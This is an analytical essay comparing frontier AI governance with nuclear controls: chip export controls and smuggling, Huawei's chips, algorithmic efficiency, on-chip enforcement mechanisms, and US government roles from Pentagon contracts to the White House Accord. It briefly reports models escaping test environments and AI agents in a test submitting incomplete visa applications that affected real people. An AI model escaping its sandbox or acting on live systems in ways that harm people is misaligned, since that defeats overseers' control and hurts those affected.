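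The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are the obvious recent precedent. Israel attacked first, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The attack on Fordow showed that building a site under a mountain does not necessarily protect it if an enemy knows where it is. Bombing can also leave much uncertain. In the months that followed, officials disagreed about how long the damage would delay Iran's nuclear program, and the IAEA could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

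But Iran is a poor guide to how the United States and China would treat each other, because it had a few enrichment sites and no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The officials decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be much riskier than attacking China would have been then.

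There are also far more AI sites to hit. New Carlisle, the largest of the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks, has about 7% of their combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If those sites hold 45% of the world's AI capacity, destroying New Carlisle would remove only about 3% of that capacity. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume elsewhere. Once they had finished training and copied the weights, destroying the original site would not destroy the model.

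*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises further objections. Deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who does not. Better chips and algorithms would probably make deterrence temporary. Sabotage could escalate, potentially to nuclear war, although the paper accepts that an unrestrained race would also increase that risk. States might also respond by building AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the standoff should not last for decades, and hope it would give states time to accept inspections.

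The threat of attack could lead a government to pay extra to spread its chips over many small, secret sites, which inspectors would also have trouble finding. Iran told the IAEA that it had built Fordow because of threats to attack its other nuclear facilities.

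## Chips and fissile material as controllable inputs

Defenders of the nuclear comparison claim that frontier models and nuclear weapons both need an excludable input, meaning one that few can make and that its makers can withhold. The input is advanced AI chips for a model and fissile material for a bomb. They think this gives outsiders another way to control frontier AI, because a government that scatters its data centres to hide them still has to get chips.

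A buyer that the makers turn away can smuggle the input, learn to make it, find a way to need less of it, or settle for someone else's finished product. If any of these is quick and cheap, the makers have little real control.

### Who makes what

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine produces by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. The process has hundreds of steps and takes months.

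Each AI processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make nearly all HBM. The largest, SK hynix of South Korea, shipped about 62% of it in the second quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, pays TSMC to make its chips. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest came from chips that Google and Amazon had designed for themselves, which TSMC also makes.

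The uranium route to a bomb starts at a mine. A mill turns the ore into a powder called yellowcake, a conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride gas, and centrifuges enrich the gas. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Producing that much at 90% enrichment takes about six tonnes of natural uranium.

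The plutonium route can avoid enrichment, because some reactors run on natural uranium. Such a reactor makes about a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat it generates. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so a 25-megawatt reactor, about the size of North Korea's at Yongbyon, would need about 320 days at full power to produce that much. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium.

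| Stage | Leading supplier | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea) | 62% (mid-2025) |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 60% of computing power |
| Uranium mining | Kazatomprom (Kazakhstan) | 20% |
| Commercial uranium enrichment | Rosatom (Russia) | a little over 40% |
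| Commercial reprocessing | Orano (France) | more than half |

On these figures, the chip supply is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Sastry and colleagues (2024) similarly noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters control, while some steps in the chip supply chain have a single company. Belfield cites the same figures to argue that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. That goes slightly too far, since the dual-use goods are things like machine tools and special steels, not fissile material.

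The commercial shares are also a poor guide to who can get a bomb. Bomb-grade uranium has no open market, and countries that wanted some have nearly always had to build a plant. Exporters can mainly withhold the machinery. Sastry and colleagues therefore compare a chip to a centrifuge, since both process something else, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This is a better match than the usual one between chips and uranium, and it makes a smuggled centrifuge the nuclear counterpart of a smuggled chip.

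### Smuggled chips and smuggled centrifuges

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that chips are not excludable in the way plutonium and enriched uranium are. They cite smuggling, Chinese competition, better algorithms and open models that are good enough for most purposes.

There is plenty of evidence of smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where sales need no American licence, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. They also allege that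 the Chinese government was among the buyers. No court has yet tested these claims.

One purchase order in the indictment was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. If each held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 a chip, and $300 million would buy about 8,500 of them. That many would be useful to a research group, but a large training site holds more than ten times as many.

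In a larger case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports. He pleaded not guilty. At the price in Lui's purchase order, each billion dollars would buy about 28,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports to China of the B300, a much newer chip.

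Prosecutions involve only the smugglers who get caught. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This suggests a serious leak, but the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips that year. Smuggling on this scale can supply a few Chinese developers, but it doesn't give China a stock of chips close to America's. The black market is also some evidence that the controls work, since few people would pay a smuggler for chips they could order openly.

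Enforcement could be tighter. American officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Nvidia calls smuggling "a losing proposition" and says its work with the police has led to prosecutions (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). Chips are also harder to detect at a border than fissile material because they are not radioactive, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

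Nuclear controls leaked badly too. From the 1980s, Abdul Qadeer Khan of Pakistan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of engineers and trading companies. A factory in Malaysia supplied him with parts that its managers said they thought were for the oil and gas industry. The parts travelled through Dubai under false paperwork. In October 2003, American and European officials diverted the ship BBC China to Taranto, Italy, and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

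If smuggling shows that an input is not excludable, then centrifuges were not excludable either, and Horowitz and Kahn's contrast looks much weaker. However, Libya never built a working enrichment plant from the many parts it bought, partly because it lacked the skills to assemble and run one. A smuggled server arrives complete, and any competent data centre technician can switch it on. A chip smuggler therefore does more for each customer than Khan did for Libya, though the customer needs thousands of chips and has to replace them as they become obsolete.

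Chip controls also have a gap with no nuclear equivalent. A Chinese company can rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre, train a model over the internet and download the weights, whereas a country that wants its uranium enriched abroad has to ship it there physically. According to Ansari, export controls assume, among other things, that somebody can prevent this kind of remote access, but they provide no means of doing so.

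The makers' governments may also decide not to withhold the input. The Los Angeles Times notes that President Trump relaxed some controls on chip sales to China in 2025. That December he said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory, if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Governments have also sold nuclear technology for money and influence, but none has proposed allowing sales of bomb-grade uranium in return for a share of the revenue.

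### Chinese chips

Horowitz and Kahn call the dominance of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States temporary. The main test of that prediction is Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In September 2026 it moved the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current model, the Ascend 950DT, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", large clusters of the older 910C chip, which would be about 384,000 chips if each cluster has the standard 384.

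Huawei's chairman Eric Xu claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast from analysts that goes further. Such shares would show that China can replace many foreign chips, but not that its own are as good, because American controls keep Nvidia's best products out of the market.

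By Huawei's own specifications, the Ascend 950 should do about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100, so DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H100s. If each generation roughly doubles the computing power of the last, as Huawei says it will, the Ascend 960 would match the H100 in 2027, five years after Nvidia released the H100. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of Huawei's numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet. Huawei says it can make up for weaker chips by connecting up to 100,000 of them in one cluster, but this takes more chips, and Huawei does not have enough.

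Huawei has admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, and it has no plans for large exports. The business site Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a component shortage. It adds that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to make fine patterns with older equipment, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. The United States has also restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024.

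The controls still hurt China four years after they began, but they also give it a strong reason to build what it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, China will still have lacked working EUV lithography, the most concentrated stage of the supply chain, about a decade after the first chip controls. The controls' effect would be temporary, as Horowitz and Kahn say, but would last at least as long as many delays to nuclear programs.

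### The attempt to corner uranium

Britain and the United States once thought they could delay a nuclear rival by controlling uranium supplies. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust, under General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, to buy up the world's uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes it as an effort to control the world market. Groves put $37.5 million into a special account that bypassed normal auditing, and the Trust bought more than 1,500 tonnes of ore from the Belgian Congo in its first year.

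The attempt appeared to succeed. Groves (1945) reported to Secretary of War Robert Patterson, in the letter *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, that the Trust's nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium. Of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, 60% were in South Africa, then part of the British Empire, and the rest were in Sweden. The Soviet Union seemed badly placed. According to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*, the country had no significant infrastructure for extracting uranium ore when Germany invaded in 1941, and it had found no promising deposits.

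The Soviet bomb took four years. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that Groves had predicted 20 and that President Truman had thought it would never come. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, reportedly said that this saved about a year. Stalin's government then mined heavily in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, including ore that no commercial company would have extracted. The 97% figure described who was producing uranium in 1945, but uranium is fairly common, and Stalin had forced labour and did not need to mine it at a profit.

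The failed prediction did not rest on ore alone. In public, Groves based it mainly on the limits of Soviet industry. War on the Rocks reports that he argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even if the Americans had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. The blueprints for Oak Ridge alone, he wrote, would weigh more than 230 tons. The Soviet test came 14 months after the article. The historian Gregg Herken has argued that Groves privately relied a good deal on the uranium monopoly too.

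American intelligence did better. In October 1946 it forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and analysts barely changed that forecast before the test, according to the CIA. The uranium shortage probably did delay the Soviet programme, since Kurchatov valued the German find so highly, but it was a mistake to assume that the delay meant a lasting American monopoly.

The same mistake is possible with chips. ASML's 100% share of EUV machine sales is weak evidence of how long a determined government would need to build its own machine. Chinese engineers do have a harder task than Soviet miners, who were looking for something that already existed underground. An EUV machine depends on thousands of specialist suppliers, and running a chip factory takes experience that nobody has fully written down. But Groves made a similar argument about Soviet industry, so confident forecasts of a long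 delay deserve suspicion. Critics can't conclude that AI is very different from nuclear weapons just because controls on chips leak.

### Why good open models do not end the demand for chips

Horowitz and Kahn argue that states will have "far less reason" to stockpile controlled chips if open models are good enough for most uses. This is a serious objection for any use that needs a fixed level of capability, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. A criminal who has downloaded a capable model needs only a few chips to run it, too few for any export control to detect.

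China's behaviour suggests that governments and companies still value chips even when models can be downloaded. Chinese developers publish some of the best open models in the world, yet Chinese demand for chips far exceeds supply. DeepSeek wants the 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia to run models it already has. A developer with millions of customers, or an army running thousands of agents at once, needs chips for every copy. Training open models also takes many chips, so a shortage would affect future open models too.

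Open models therefore weaken chip controls against small users much more than against large ones. Nuclear controls follow the reverse pattern, working best against terrorists and poor states because they are the least able to build an enrichment plant.

### How much of the input one needs

Nuclear physics sets a rough lower limit on the material a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough. Decades of work by some of the world's best-funded laboratories reduced the published requirement by only about a third. The IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is a rule of thumb, and some experts think it is too high, but inspectors can be confident that it will be about as valid next year as it is now.

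No such limit applies to a given level of AI capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold each year, or more than fivefold at the fast end of the range.

Suppose a certain capability takes 100,000 chips and three months of training today. The table shows how many chips would be needed to reach it in the same time if the requirement fell by a factor of three or six each year and the chips themselves did not improve.

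| Years from now | Falling threefold a year | Falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,333 | 16,667 |
| 2 | 11,111 | 2,778 |
| 3 | 3,704 | 463 |
| 4 | 1,235 | 77 |
| 5 | 412 | 13 |

After five years, the requirement falls by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in the slower case and 7,776 (6⁵) in the faster one. If the same were true of uranium, the IAEA would have to lower its 25-kilogram threshold to about 103 grams or 3 grams, respectively. A shipment of 8,500 chips, the size of the one that prosecutors attribute to Lui, would be enough after two and a quarter years in the slower case and about 16 months in the faster one. After five years, the chips required might fit in a few racks or even a cupboard, far too small a site for anyone to identify as a data centre from space.

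The example may exaggerate what a small developer could do. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the measured progress came from changes that help mainly in very large training runs, so a group with 412 chips might not get the full benefit. Developers have also become more secretive about their methods, which slows the spread of the latest improvements. But chips improve each year, which further reduces the number needed.

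Nuclear technology has also become more efficient, but more slowly. The diffusion plants that followed Oak Ridge's K-25 used roughly 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment, and that improvement took decades. At a threefold annual rate, AI algorithms become 50 times as efficient in about three and a half years. A more efficient centrifuge also still has to produce 25 kilograms of enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh.

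This is the strongest of Horowitz and Kahn's objections, and unlike the lead of ASML or TSMC, it does not depend on government action. How serious it is depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability from everyone else permanently, chip controls will fail, because the capability will eventually require too few chips to control. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such policies might influence when a capability becomes available rather than whether it does. They wanted governments to use the most powerful chips to prepare defences while governments could still control those chips.

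Restricting chips remains useful for longer if the aim is to keep a rival behind, because the leader can use better algorithms too. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a fourfold rise each year. If algorithms also triple what each unit of compute can do each year, effective compute rises twelvefold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good algorithms would then be log 10 ÷ log 12 years behind, or about 11 months. With a hundredth of the chips, it would be 22 months behind. These delays shrink if the rival's chip supply grows faster than the leader's. Nuclear suppliers could hope to achieve much more by withholding a comparable share of uranium, because a country with only a tenth of the material for one bomb cannot build it.

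### Controls inside the chip

Because export controls don't track chips after sale, some researchers want to build controls into the hardware. Ansari reviews 20 such mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. One design would put thousands of tiny off-switches on every chip. Each switch would count down an allowance of calculations and stop the chip when the allowance runs out, unless the owner gets a new licence. A switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of the 80 billion on an H100.

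Another design puts the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This is easier to protect against tampering but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option uses counters that H100s already contain. Ansari thinks these would be the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and the chip's software can access them. He would use them first for domestic rules, where companies have some reason to cooperate, and keep the sealed designs for international agreements.

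Ansari proposes holding controls to the standard that IAEA inspectors apply to their seals and cameras. Tampering should leave evidence, but a control need not be impossible to defeat. This seems reasonable, though a broken seal in a nuclear plant helps only because an inspector returns to check it, and no international body has the right to inspect AI chips.

Timing is a harder problem. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would most need, including meters on chips and proofs of what a developer has trained, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to spread them widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Over five and a half years, even the slower rate of algorithmic progress would cut the number of chips needed for a fixed capability by a factor of about 420. The companies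 that would have to install the meters may also have lost some of their dominance by then, and the chips already in use would have no meters.

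## How national-security institutions became involved

Nobody is likely to put meters on the world's AI chips unless governments require it. Critics of the nuclear comparison correctly point out that private firms, not governments, are building AI, but a government can still buy, test, guard, regulate or own the technology, and these roles give it very different amounts of power.

### A ladder of involvement

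| Rung | What the government does | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys the technology or pays for research | Yes |
| Adviser | Tests products and recommends changes | Yes |
| Security partner | Shares secrets with developers and helps protect them from spies and sabotage | Yes |
| Supervisor | Demands information, inspections or minimum standards by law | No, but a developer that complies can build what it likes |
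| Controller | Decides what developers may build or release | No |
| Owner | Holds the materials, the plants or the company | There is no independent developer left to refuse |

The most important step is from security partner to supervisor, because every role before supervisor depends on the developer's consent. Governments can also skip roles, hold several at once, or return to earlier ones.

### From a $6,000 grant to a state monopoly

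In 1939 almost all research on fission took place in universities, and the physicists had to persuade the American government to take an interest. Szilard drafted a warning letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August. Roosevelt learned of the letter in October and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. At the committee's first meeting, an army officer told the physicists that morale, not new weapons, won wars. The committee provided only $6,000 for materials.

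In June 1940 the work moved to a new research committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush, which gave contracts to universities. The Army took over construction in the summer of 1942, and General Groves took command that September. By May 1943 the Army had also taken over the remaining research contracts, so in less than four years the government had gone from buying research to owning the project.

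The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made that ownership permanent. Congress gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission title to all fissile material in the country and to the plants that produced it, and made private ownership of either illegal. The Act also created "restricted data", which covered information about making bombs or fissile material even if its author did not work for the government. A physicist could therefore create a state secret by writing down a new idea about bomb design.

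Private companies nevertheless did most of the work. In June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people, of whom only about 1,800 were soldiers. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford. Union Carbide ran K-25 at Oak Ridge, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran the plant that separated isotopes with magnets. Even Los Alamos had a contractor, the University of California. The Commission kept this system after the war, and Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge until 1984.

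Private firms also helped build the bomb, so it is misleading to contrast states that build bombs with firms that build AI. But those firms worked on different terms from AI developers. DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War. It gave up any patents, could not sell plutonium to anyone else, and had no say in how the Army used it. DuPont also had no other possible buyer, whereas an AI developer has millions and can therefore pay for its own research and set conditions on its product.

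The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the government's monopoly by letting companies own reactors under a licence. The Commission still owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The government kept its monopoly on weapons. This arrangement is probably a better precedent for AI than the Manhattan Project, because it dealt with private companies selling something useful. It was also far stricter than anything American AI developers face now, since nobody could start a power reactor without the government's permission.

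### How the Pentagon became a customer

OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when The Intercept reported that the company had deleted those words. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic announced it would supply Claude to those agencies through Palantir and Amazon. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By July 2025, the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

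These contracts made the government a customer, but a minor one. Even if Anthropic had received its entire $200 million in one year, that would have been about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by the summer of 2026.

Some of the government's work with AI companies went beyond buying their products. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by all three American nuclear weapons laboratories. In June Anthropic released versions of Claude for classified networks. Specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge and helped Anthropic build a filter that detects worrying conversations about it. Anthropic needed the government as a security partner for this work because the company has no right to know which facts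 about bombs are secret.

The government's comparisons with the Manhattan Project go well beyond these arrangements. Energy Secretary Wright, whose department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the programme mainly connects government data and supercomputers, and the leading AI developers take part under voluntary agreements. Even the congressional commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 did not propose state ownership of private AI and cloud companies, but wanted the government to offer them long contracts and priority for supplies.

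### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The terms of those contracts caused a public fight in early 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful military use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In February officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term usually reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that, by making both threats, officials were treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

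Anthropic refused and lost its contract. The Pentagon applied the label in March, and Trump and Hegseth set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, so it could cost the company far more than losing the contract did. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the government's move "Orwellian". War on the Rocks later reported that the courts had found it unlawful.

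Critics of the nuclear comparison can fairly cite this dispute. A supplier told the Pentagon what it could not do with a product, and a court took the supplier's side. DuPont never tried to restrict the Army's choice of bombing targets. But within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks, so the Pentagon had another supplier. A company can limit what the government does with its models, but this constrains the government much less when several others sell something similar.

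The dispute also raised the possibility that the government could control AI models without a new law. Officials never carried out their threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the act lets the president change how a model behaves.

### Testing before release

The United States government briefly supervised frontier AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make them report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

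Voluntary testing survived at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, whose director chaired the Uranium Committee in 1939. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with CAISI from 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, Tom's Hardware reports. It tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. But it has no permanent basis in law, and it acts as an adviser that can't stop a release.

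In April, Anthropic showed that its Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The White House then considered government review of models before release. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft of an executive order would have made review compulsory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model. The order Trump signed on 2 June made review voluntary and allowed up to 30 days.

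Under that order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, runs classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies. The order explicitly forbids using this process to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

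In 2026 the White House gave an intelligence agency the lead role in judging commercial AI models, but almost no power over the companies that make them. This is an odd contrast with 1946, when Congress took control of the bomb from the Army and gave a civilian agency enormous powers over it.

Ropes & Gray expects voluntary arrangements like this to become harder to refuse, because a company that stays out while its competitors join may look reckless. That is plausible, but the pressure would come from customers, insurers and courts, and a company willing to put up with it could still release its model.

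CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the government finished the framework in early August without disclosing its contents. Twenty-eight organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump in September to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that a process known only to the largest companies could favour them over smaller and open-source developers. Its signatories also worry that early access gives officials the power to restrict what the public can use. If they are right, the government may have more influence over releases than the order's text implies, but outsiders can't tell while the framework is secret.

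### The accord of 29 September

After a summer in which models repeatedly escaped their test environments, Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what officials call the White House Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's four points, which cover internal controls on models, staff with the power to apply them, outside audits and a board committee to review the results.

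The accord includes no means of enforcement. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", and that the vice-president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was only a start.

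Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce by then how it will stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. Its board committee is also supposed to meet by that date, though CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" for this.

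These dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has no auditor in January, anyone can see that it broke its commitment. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the White House has not said what happens to a company that misses a date. American companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and regulators can punish auditors who do poor work.

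### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had begun to call "super intelligence". He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton's deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

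The Director of National Intelligence coordinates spy agencies and cannot regulate companies. His appointment suggests that the White House sees frontier AI largely as a security matter, but it gave the government no new powers over developers. The group's members include Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance. Hindustan Times reports that two Democratic members of Congress complained that the group had no authority from Congress and might be a public-relations exercise.

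The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says the adoption started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The group commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

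The most important open question before the group is probably whether developers will have to use that system. Hindustan Times reports that the charter covers whether the law should require them to report such incidents. The group's leaders have already told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat".

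His example was an Anthropic test between May and August in which AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying that officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. The episode does not show that officials could have forced Anthropic to do so, because a company with a reputation to protect and government work to win back has good reasons to comply anyway.

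The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Prosecutors must notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI and before they bring charges. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the founding memorandum also commits the task force to advising on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Its prosecutors can charge anyone who breaks existing laws, including those against hacking, but they cannot set safety standards for models.

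### A microphone at OpenAI

In early October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on charges, not yet tested in court, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The Justice Department says the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. Executives allegedly used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. Asianet Newsable reports that Clayton cited the case when he warned about commercial and state-sponsored spying, but did not say that a state was behind this one.

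At Los Alamos the Army decided whom to clear, read people's letters and controlled the gates, yet Klaus Fuchs still spied for Moscow. OpenAI does its own vetting, and the FBI steps in when it suspects a crime. Developers therefore protect what officials describe as a national asset much less than the Army protected the bomb. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, though this is a suspicion, not a documented theft. A proven theft by a foreign state would give Washington a strong argument for taking over security at the leading companies, even if the government left the rest of their business alone.

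### Proposals for compulsory rules

The states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, with fines for failing to do so. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for much stronger powers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists these recommendations, which include independent testing throughout a model's development, state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and power to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

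The last two would make California a controller, but they are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. In December 2025, Trump also directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

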